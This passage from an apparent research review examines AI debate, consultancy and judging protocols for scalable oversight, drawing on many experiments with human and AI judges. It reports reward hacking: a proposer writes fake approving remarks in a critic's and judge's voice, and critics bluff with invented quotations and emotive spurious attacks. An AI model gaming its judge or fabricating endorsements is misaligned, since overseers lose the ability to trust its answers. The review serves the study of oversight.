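Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat. For example, an engineer could compare the two databases rather than ask the AI whether it is sure about the script, since asking could prompt another well-organised defence.

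### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

Preemptive rebuttal would matter more for everyday use if models did it without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) reports on 6,000 simulated conversations in which one AI model played a user seeking advice and another answered. The topics came from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. A separate AI model then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

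All but three of the 7,657 labelled replies contained at least one technique. Logical appeals appeared in 69% and framing (presenting something in a favourable or unfavourable light) in 34%. Among 372 popular human comments on the same topics, 63% contained at least one technique and 23% contained a logical appeal. Such high rates are unsurprising with a label as broad as logical appeal, since any advice that comes with a reason might qualify. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

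The audit does not count preemptive rebuttals separately. A reply that raised an objection and answered it would probably count as a logical appeal or as framing, along with many replies that contained no rebuttal. The audit therefore can't show how often models answer objections in advance.

One result suggests that telling a model to be persuasive makes it less open about doubts. With that instruction in the prompt, the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect on the question for themselves fell by nearly 18 percentage points, to 4%. Users who get less of this encouragement have fewer occasions to think of objections the model left out.

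The audit's findings also differ from the consultants' experience. In the audit, the models used much the same mix of techniques whether the simulated user asked an open question, corrected the model or argued with it, while GPT-4 seemed to change tactics as the consultants pushed back. The audit covered newer models and a wider range of topics, but its users were simulated and followed a set style. A consultant whose recommendation depends on the answer may keep raising the same doubt for longer than a simulated user would.

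## Experiments with AI judges and trained debaters

The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues recorded how models write when they aren't rewarded for persuading anyone. Studying how they write when they are rewarded for winning takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers use another AI model as the judge. Their experiments show which arguments this reward produces. When the questions have known answers, the experiments also show whether the judge is responding to better answers or only to more persuasive arguments.

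Results from AI judges may not apply to people, since a habit that persuades a small language model might only irritate a human reader. In many of these experiments, the debaters and the judge also come from the same family of models, so they may overlook the same things.

### Training a proposer with and without a critic

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. Each round of training went like this:

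1. The model, acting as proposer, reasons in private and then writes out a solution.
2. In the debate version, the same model, now with a critic's instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and any critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is the remaining share.

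The judge never changes during training. Working alone, it solves about two-thirds of the problems. The team used the answer key only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the proposer directly for correct answers.

Without a critic, the setup is open consultancy with a judge who asks no questions. In that version, the proposer's reward kept climbing while the share of correct answers rose and then fell, as the theory of judge hacking predicts. With a critic, the share of correct answers reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

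| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points (45%) of the 4.7-point gap between the judge's result and the answer key's. That gain is small, and it comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. The steadiness matters more in practice, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

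To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP incorrect ones, and rejects TN incorrect answers and FN correct ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge who guesses. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones has a coefficient of 0.20. If preemptive rebuttal raises those rates to 70% and 50%, the coefficient is still 0.20. So a technique that helped correct and incorrect answers equally would increase the proposer's reward but barely change the coefficient.

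Without a critic, the reward rose and the coefficient fell steadily, so the proposer's new habits probably helped wrong answers more than right ones, perhaps partly because the judge already accepted most of the right ones. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

Two other remedies failed. Having the judge compare two solutions sped up the hacking, and requiring the proposer to write its solution in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. One result supports the idea that lies are hard to defend. When instructed to give wrong answers and make them look right, the proposer returned to correct answers during training, apparently because those were the easier way to win.

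According to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, only the proposer's first turn matters after training, when a developer would discard the critic and any later rebuttals. A habit of answering objections in advance would still reach users, because those answers are part of the solution, while a habit of live rebuttal would not. Debate training also gives the proposer an incentive to answer objections in advance, because its solution has to survive an attack that the critic writes after reading it.

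### Approving remarks from an absent critic

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert remarks into its solutions written as if by a critic or the judge. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, one at a time, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer counted the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that might still be on the pile and answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon. For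 each subset of *k* remaining letters from the first seven, there are therefore *k* + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the correct total is 704.

The proposer then wrote a review in the critic's voice that went through the argument in five steps and approved all of them, including the mistaken one. It followed this with remarks in the judge's voice praising the logic. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

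This resembles preemptive rebuttal in that the speaker supplies the opponent's turn as well as its own, but the invented critic raises no objection for the speaker to answer. The critic's turn is closer to a made-up endorsement. It comes nearest to preemptive rebuttal when the critic brings up the case in which no letters are left and says it is fine. None of the voices raises an objection about when letter 9 arrives, which would have exposed the error.

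The instructions may have given the proposer the idea of inventing approval. They said that an opponent named Bob would look for any error and that the proposer's solution had to withstand his critique, even though this version of training had no Bob. It would have been natural to respond by listing likely objections and answering them, but training favoured inventing approval, which is easier because it doesn't require working out what the objections are.

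The team also saw the proposer use authoritative language, take mathematical shortcuts and declare problems flawed. The team didn't report that proposers learned to answer anticipated objections, but it wasn't testing for that.

With a real critic, the proposer didn't develop the same habit of impersonation, though it still took shortcuts. The team doesn't know exactly how the critic prevents hacking. One plausible explanation is that the proposer's claim that the critic found no flaws loses credibility if the critic then names one. The dishonest debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" had a similar problem after denying an objection that the opponent could prove with a quotation.

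The published debates contain at least one preemptive rebuttal. In that debate, the problem was to find every *x* for which three expressions form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The proposer used a standard equation that can mislead if the first term is zero. The proposer pointed this out, checked that case separately and found no extra solution. The critic claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the argument. The judge reworked the algebra at length and correctly ruled for the proposer.

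Answering the objection in advance didn't stop the critic from raising it, and it gave the critic something to quote. The judge still chose the correct answer because the judge could redo the algebra. An engineer who can't follow the migration script would have to rely on the two sides' descriptions of it.

### Critics that win through length and force

In the preliminary runs, which had no word limits, critics dominated by writing at length, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized critics more the further they went over. Training went similarly under all three limits, though critics with 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The limits may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

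The limits didn't apply to the proposer's solution. They stop the critic from winning through length, but leave the proposer free to try.

Even with the limits, the critics still behaved badly in some ways. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. They learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems and to demand a verdict in bold type and capitals.

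The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Critics facing this judge often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. When the proposer could rebut the critique live, the judge stayed more reliable, and the proposer's accuracy nearly matched what it reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Live rebuttal brought no benefit with the stronger judge.

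A further experiment trained critics using the answer key, to test whether a critic that has the right answer can convey it to the judge. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do it reasonably well. Critics rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts changed too little or too unpredictably for them to learn much. A critic can therefore detect a flaw and still fail to convince the judge of it, even when there is no preemptive rebuttal.

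*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses a concurrent project that used easier problems. The proposer again became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. It called solutions inadequate in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected correct ones increasingly often. In a version with more turns, the critic learned to agree with the proposer and then condemn the solution in the final speech, which the proposer had no chance to answer.

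One argument for preemptive rebuttal is that when the critic speaks last, a proposer with a correct answer can respond to the final objection only by anticipating it. A judge who ignored all preemptive answers would leave that proposer with no defence against that objection.

The DeepMind team also observed that skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving problems did. They suggested that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Preemptive rebuttal would carry over just as well, because almost any claim has some objection that is easy to answer.

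### Choosing the most convincing of fifty answers

Training a model is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating many arguments and selecting the ones that won. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct, with or without the critiques and rebuttals. The main tests used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

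The selection method, called best-of-*n*, draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. It selects the solution ranked *r*-th from the bottom among *N* with probability (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, it selects the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The researchers can increase *n* to imitate stronger training and see whether the selected solutions become more accurate as well as more convincing.

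With no critic, selecting more convincing solutions lowered accuracy on programming questions but raised it by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles. An ordinary critic reduced the harm from selection on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. Using the most damaging of several critiques instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference, although the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect.

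Arcadia Alignment also checked whether debate helped only because it used more text, by giving the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest full debate. Debate still led to more accurate solutions on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on proofs. The extra budget was for working out the answer, so this control doesn't show what would happen if the proposer used the space to answer objections.

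In one of the programming examples, a weak preemptive answer drew two different critiques. The problem asked how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The program's author guessed a formula and noted in a code comment that it gave the right result, 20, for the sample case. This reassurance is weak, much like the migration script's matching counts, because the author had chosen the formula to fit the sample.

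In the first critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no mismatch, but still insisted that the formula must be wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In the second, the critic named a network with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the right figure was 4. This specific objection brought the judge's estimate down to zero despite the proposer's reassurance. The right figure is 5, so the formula does fail there, but the critic also miscalculated.

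Specific objections also have to come early. To save money, the researchers had turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so critics often raised several mistaken objections before reaching a valid one. By then, according to Arcadia Alignment, the judge would have reason to distrust the critic.

### One critique, with and without further speeches

In most of these experiments, the critic had to argue against the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic decide whether to agree. They tested five pairings of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. Their longer comparison, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics and separates the effect of the first critique from that of the later speeches.

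The scores below are macro-F1 scores, which average the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. This measure penalises a judge who agrees with everything. If 60% of answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Answer only | Answer and proposer's defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
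| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
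| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight pairings. In the two logic pairings and the stronger Qwen pairing on code, the published figures imply that discrimination rose by 26 to 29 points. A single critique produced almost all of that gain, and removing the later speeches changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in those pairings.

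Rebuttals were more useful in the DeepMind and Arcadia experiments, at least with weak judges or on some tasks. The critics' instructions may explain the difference. A critic who has to attack every solution will make false accusations that need an answer, while a critic who is allowed to agree has less reason to make them.

None of these experiments randomly assigned some proposers to use preemptive rebuttal. The closest comparison is between the first two columns of scores. In the second column, the proposer makes further speeches defending its answer and no critic has spoken, so any objection it answers is one nobody has raised.

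On the maths problems, all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence, by 7 to 11 points. On logic and code, the changes ranged from a 1-point loss to a 5-point gain. For the gpt-oss pairing on maths, debate beat consultancy, but the judge did just as well with the answer alone as with debate, so the critic only offset the harm done by the proposer's speeches. After reading transcripts, Elasky and colleagues concluded that consultancy led the less capable models into false agreement much more often than debate or the answer alone did.

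Defence speeches contain explanation and repetition as well as answers to objections, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to their effect on judges. On the logic puzzles, the proposer's explanations helped judges recognise correct answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones.

The defence does not seem to have worked by stopping judges from checking. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that, in all five pairings, judges had done their own checking somewhat more often with the defence than without it. For the gpt-oss judge on code, the rates were 82% with the defence and 67% without. But the comparison leaves out wrong verdicts, where the defence might have made the judge less careful.

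A critic had a much larger effect on how often the gpt-oss judge did its own checking, but it made the judge check less. When given a critique, the judge did its own checking in only 16% to 31% of the correct verdicts. It mostly summarised what each side had claimed. A critic helps when it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tests what the critic says. A judge who only reports that one side raised an objection and the other answered it would also be easily swayed by preemptive rebuttal.

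### Which speaker the judge favours

The first speaker in a debate can answer objections before the opponent makes them, but the second can respond to what the first has said. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which they took turns. Four models debated 145 questions of morality or opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each side made three speeches of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

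When the sides took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. Any benefit first speakers got from anticipating objections didn't offset the second speaker's advantages of replying to each speech and having the last word. Carro and colleagues didn't record whether first speakers used preemptive rebuttal. The questions have no agreed answers, so the results don't show whether the bias toward second speakers made verdicts worse.

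They also found that an argument's apparent quality can be a poor guide to whether it wins. When another model, GPT-5, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it tended to rate the ones that went against the debater's own earlier opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Yet debaters won more often when they argued for their own opinion. Asking an AI model to grade preemptive rebuttals for thoroughness might therefore reveal little about their effect on verdicts.

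By contrast, the human judges in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues tended to favour the first speaker. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the judges alone. Six AI judges who read the same debates as people provide a fairer comparison, and they did better on the stories where people did worse. They gave only a few verdicts, but the difference is a reason to test a persuasive technique on people before assuming it affects them as it affects AI judges.

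## Experiments that change the judging procedure

Developers may not want to stop a model from answering objections in advance, since some of the answers are sound. They can instead change how the judge reaches a verdict, for example by adding an opponent, having the judge think of objections, or collecting votes from several judges. Researchers have tested several such changes, but none of these experiments varied whether the speaker used preemptive rebuttal. Their results therefore show whether a procedure makes judges more accurate in general, but not whether it reduces the effect of preemptive rebuttal.

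### Debate and consultancy with 507 judgments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study led by Maria Victoria Carro, collected 507 judgments from people on scientific and technical questions. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false, about ten subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up.

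1. The judge answers a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. About half the judges get it wrong.
2. The judge picks one of the two specific statements and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words, both writing at the same time. In consultancy, one copy defends one statement and the judge questions it.
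4. The judge picks again.

Some judges then discussed the debate with other people or with two AI models. The researchers also calculated how groups of three would have voted.

| Procedure | Right at the start | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
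| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The 16-point gain from debate was statistically significant (p = .028), but it probably overstates the effect of debate. The two discussion groups read the same kind of debate before they talked to anyone, and they gained only 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing but still means about two in five verdicts were wrong.

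Consultancy changed more minds than debate, without making judges more accurate. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 judges who started with the wrong answer switched, as did 18 of the 41 who started with the right one. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 who started wrong switched, but only 4 of the 38 who started right. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 among consultancy judges and from 58 to 68 among debate judges. A lone advocate can therefore have a large effect on judges' verdicts and confidence while they remain almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

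In the published opening turns, both debaters used something like preemptive rebuttal. The debater for the ban argued that Concorde's success contradicted the idea that supersonic flight was unviable. The other debater wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Neither had seen the other's argument, though both knew the two statements, and each had two more turns to expose a bad answer.

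People could still be corrected despite their prior beliefs, which the inoculation experiments had put in doubt. Judges who got the general question wrong went from 20% to 44% right on the specific one. But they were still wrong more often than right, and the gain within this group was not statistically significant.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has some weaknesses. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Debate judges earned an average of £16.93 an hour and consultancy judges £11.48, which may have affected their effort. No outside expert checked the statements, and the questions required factual knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. The researchers also assigned the debaters fixed statements, so the results don't show how judges would do against a debater trained to find the claims judges are most likely to get wrong.

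Half the statements that consultants defended were false, as in most consultancy studies. *Confirmation bias* instead tested evaluators who knew that a model was right most of the time. Showing them arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the procedures tested had no overall advantage. An opponent may help mostly when the model is wrong, which is rare enough that the benefit barely changes average accuracy. Those rare wrong answers are the cases that matter for a script that copies a company's order history.

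### Separate votes and group discussion

After collecting the data, the researchers in Carro's study simulated group votes by sorting 216 individual judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They determined each group's verdict either by simple majority or by weighting each vote by the confidence the judge had reported after the debate.

Most of the benefit of majority voting is what probability theory predicts. If each judge is right 59% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 63% of the time, which is close to the observed 62.5%. Weighting votes by confidence raised the observed accuracy to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups out of 72. Under both methods, the number of correct verdicts rose by the same amount from before the debate to after it.

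Weighting by confidence helps only if confident judges are right more often. In this study, accuracy was 61% among all the judges in the analysis and 75% among those who were at least 85% confident. But in the detective-story debates, even the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Suppose three engineers separately read the migration AI's message and a critic's reply. One understands the shared-timestamp problem and is 95% confident that the script is unsafe. The other two lean towards approving it, each with 40% confidence. If votes are weighted by confidence, the script fails by 95 to 80. But if fifteen well-answered objections have raised the other two engineers' confidence to 70%, it passes by 140 to 95. A technique that makes judges more confident without making them more accurate can therefore undermine confidence-weighted voting.

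Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The engineers should at least record their verdicts before talking, so that the other two can't change the vote of the person who understands timestamps.

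### Panels of AI judges

The same study also tested panels of three and seven AI judges, which are cheap enough to use in large numbers. The models' training had already covered many of the facts, so the researchers instructed some judges to hold a correct general belief and others to hold a false one. Each panel then read a debate, and some panels discussed it. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any procedure.

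The mix of judges mattered more. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% immediately after the debate to 48.1% after discussion, while seven judges drawn from five different models went from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each of the varied judges also had a persona with its own demographic details, so either the models or the personas could have caused the improvement. The researchers did not test varied panels with separate voting instead of discussion, which might have worked as well.

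Identical judges tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority changed their answers in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges were more likely to give up a right belief than to correct a wrong one (26% v. 18%). The pattern reversed in the varied panels. Requiring a unanimous decision cut the accuracy of three identical judges from 49% to 44% during the discussion.

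Single AI judges also responded to debate differently from people. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when it was assigned the right general belief (91% to 93%) and less accurate when it was assigned the wrong one (13% to 8%). Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of this may be because judges with an assigned belief had to hold it but also revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and a model may have trouble doing both.

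### Considering the opposite

A judge can also look for objections without an opponent. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite possibility or gave them materials that made it more noticeable. Both methods worked better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

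Later experiments applied the method to anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull later estimates towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) reported mixed results. After seeing a high anchor, people who considered the opposite rated a supplier lower on cost than people who did not (5.75 v. 6.21) and gave a lower likelihood of using it again (68% v. 74%), but the two groups' ratings of its service did not differ significantly.

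These effects are on bias and attitudes, and a less biased judge is not always more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) describes two ways the method might work without improving people's reasoning. People might split the difference between two possibilities, or they might feel less certain and choose a middle answer.

Suppose that after reading the AI's messages, an engineer is on average 80% confident in good scripts and 70% confident in bad ones. If considering the opposite moves each figure halfway to 50%, they become 65% and 60%. An engineer who requires 70% confidence now rejects both kinds of script. This prevents lost orders, but the engineer has become more cautious and is no better at telling good scripts from bad ones.

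Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, measured accuracy directly. They gave 293 current and future German police officers a case based on a real murder in the Netherlands, for which a court had convicted an innocent man. After their first analysis, the officers learned that the suspect could not have reached the park until seven minutes before the end of the period in which the murder took place. Some then listed how this evidence supported their analysis, while others listed how it contradicted their analysis. All rated the suspect's guilt from 0 to 100.

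Instructing the officers to try to prove themselves wrong did not make them more accurate. Average guilt ratings were between 42 and 45 in every group, and the data were nearly seven times as likely if the instruction had no effect as if it had one. Officers who had worked in criminal investigation rated the innocent man about 9 points guiltier than the others did.

Two details make the result less discouraging. In a pilot test, people did not find the innocent man clearly more suspicious than an unknown attacker, so there may have been little bias to remove. Officers who looked for contradictions also proposed more next steps that would test their assumptions, although this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded officers who had not followed the instructions. Similarly, an engineer who asks "What would show that this script loses records?" may remain just as confident but decide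 to compare the two databases, which would reveal the missing records.

The wording of the request may matter. Lenz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by O'Brien in which telling people to find evidence against their own hypothesis reduced confirmation bias, but asking them to think of alternative hypotheses did not. In another experiment, by Maegherman and colleagues, telling people to look for evidence against a verdict made them consider more of the evidence in the defendant's favour but did not change how guilty they thought the defendant was.

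### Listing objections before reading the case

If a judge writes down objections before reading the AI's message, the message can't determine which ones the judge thinks of. The engineer would first see only the claim that the script loses no records and a short description of how it works. The engineer's list might include dropped connections, garbled letters and records that change during the copy. The message doesn't answer the last objection, so it stays on the list and leads the engineer towards shared timestamps.

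The experiments on considering the opposite don't test this timing well. The experts in the anchoring study argued against a figure they had already seen, and the police officers had already committed to an analysis. Listing objections first might therefore work better, but it has not been tested for judging AI arguments.

The procedure also depends on what the judge knows. An engineer who has never thought about shared timestamps could spend an hour listing counter-arguments and still leave them out. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) compared people who had to write at least three counter-arguments themselves with people who received three ready-made ones. The study recommends supplying the arguments and training people to recognise the bias.

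### Checklists and scores by criterion

A checklist makes the judge consider items that the speaker didn't choose. Before reading the message, the engineer could take a standard checklist for copying databases, with items such as interrupted connections, text encoding, field lengths, deleted records and records with equal sort values. The engineer would score each item from the code or a test before giving an overall verdict. Fifteen good answers about connections would count towards only one item and leave the score for equal sort values blank.

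General research on decisions gives some support for working this way. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015) reports that many studies found decisions more accurate when people broke the relevant information into parts and reorganised it. This broad finding comes from other kinds of decision, so it can't be used to estimate how much a checklist would help someone judging an AI's argument.

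A checklist meant to help judges notice omissions can also lead them to overlook whatever it leaves out. People who saw an incomplete diagram of reasons for a car not starting failed to allow for the missing branches, and a checklist that leaves out equal sort values could falsely reassure the engineer in the same way. Letting the AI write the checklist would be worse, because the checklist would then have the same omissions as the AI's argument. Someone would have to add the cause of each missed failure to the checklist.

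### Warnings about persuasive techniques

Warnings take almost no effort to give, but they have a poor record. Lenz and colleagues cite a review by Neal and colleagues, which found that telling people about confirmation bias is not enough to reduce it in criminal investigations. In the detective-story debates, people who noticed which side was using a manipulative technique were no better at finding the culprit.

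An AI judge may follow a warning more reliably. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, told AI models to check a message's logic and evidence and to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. The models then gave in to wrong arguments less often. But the model had originally answered every factual question in the analysis correctly, so a model that ignored all arguments would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can also prevent a model from accepting useful corrections.

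A general warning applies to good messages as well as bad ones, so it would be more useful to tell the engineer to do something specific, such as ask for a record-by-record comparison whenever a message includes the claim that nothing is missing.

### A critic who writes first

Everything the engineer can do alone depends on the engineer thinking of the right objection. A critic can supply it, and can do so before the AI's wording has influenced anyone:

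1. A second AI system receives the script and the claim that it loses no records, but not the first system's message.
2. It writes down its strongest objections, including the one about shared timestamps.
3. The engineer reads these objections and then the first system's message.
4. The engineer crosses off each objection that the message really answers.

With the original message, the engineer sees the timestamp objection and no answer to it. If the message answers a distorted version of the objection, in which records overwrite each other, the engineer can compare that version with the critic's wording. If it gives the weak answer that the counts match, the engineer at least knows what problem the counts have to rule out. The critic then needs a second turn to explain why they don't rule it out, since it wrote its objections without seeing the answer.

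Researchers have not tested this version on people, but *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) gives a reason to expect it to help. In the 2019 experiments it describes, honest human debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's misleading account of a problem than when they made their own case. Similarly, a critic who starts from the AI's list of objections has already accepted the AI's account of what could go wrong.

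Police work is a less encouraging comparison. After the wrongful conviction in the park murder, Dutch police began asking an investigator from outside the team to challenge its theory. According to Lenz and colleagues, this can encourage critical thinking, but the effects are subtle and depend on how open the team's leaders are to criticism.

### Simultaneous turns

Simultaneous turns work similarly, except that both systems are full debaters. The engineer receives both openings together. The AI's covers connections, letters and long entries, while the critic's explains how shared timestamps lead to missing records. Both reply in later rounds. The AI can still answer objections in advance, but the engineer reads the critic's actual objection at the same time as the preemptive answer.

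Carro's 2026 study, the study by Khan and colleagues, and the earlier debates between people all used simultaneous turns. None of them also showed human judges the same debates with alternating turns, so how much the timing contributed is unknown. Simultaneous turns also require at least one round after the openings, because debaters can easily fail to address each other in their openings.

### Cross-examination

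Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to counter debaters who change what they mean when challenged. In their free-text debates, dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention elsewhere. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably find the right answer. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a claim. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adapt its answer to later arguments.

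Suppose the migration AI writes that its counts of records read and written match, so no records are missing:

1. The developer saves a copy of the AI at that point.
2. The critic asks the copy whether "records read" includes every record in the old database.
3. If the copy says yes, the critic shows the line of code that skips record 1,001.
4. If it says no, the critic points out that matching counts can't show that nothing is missing.
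5. If different copies give different answers, the critic shows the engineer the contradiction.

The critic questions the AI privately, and the engineer acting as judge reads only the exchange the critic chooses to show. If a message never mentions timestamps, the critic can ask what happens when two records have the same timestamp, which forces the AI to commit to an answer.

Cross-examination has theoretical support. If the judge is a fast algorithm, ordinary debate can settle problems in the complexity class PSPACE. Adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. Barnes and colleagues also thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but they reported no accuracy figures. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

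The rules could be unfair to an honest AI that sometimes makes mistakes. A debater may ask it the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong. It would be better for the judge to see all ten answers.

### Checked quotations and length limits

In a debate about a story, software can confirm that a quotation really appears in the text. In the migration script example, it would mark any line of code that a debater has copied exactly. The AI could no longer invent a safeguard, and the critic could point to the line that starts each new batch with a later timestamp. In the early story experiments, quotations helped judges more than arguments did. But the AI can still quote fifteen harmless lines and omit a harmful one.

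Length limits prevent long lists of objections and answers. Carro's 2026 study allowed 100 words per turn, which leaves room for perhaps three objections with short answers. Such limits could also matter for AI judges, because Zhao and colleagues found that adding text made messages more persuasive even when the text was meaningless. Messages without the persuader's reasoning changed a correct answer to the wrong one 46% of the time. The rate rose to 66% with the reasoning, 62% with meaningless filler of the same length, and 71% when the conclusion was repeated instead.

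A word limit removes filler but doesn't prevent omissions, since the original message about the script has only three objections. It also restricts the critic. A fairer limit might count the words in the speeches but not quoted code or test results, though nobody has tested that on judges.

### Comparing the procedures

In the table, "untested" means that no experiment discussed here has measured how the procedure affects people's accuracy when they judge AI arguments.

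| Procedure | Weakness it addresses | Best evidence | Tested on people? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate instead of consultancy | No one challenges the speaker | Accuracy rose about 10 points with debate and did not rise with consultancy in Carro's 2026 study | Yes | A second debater and more reading |
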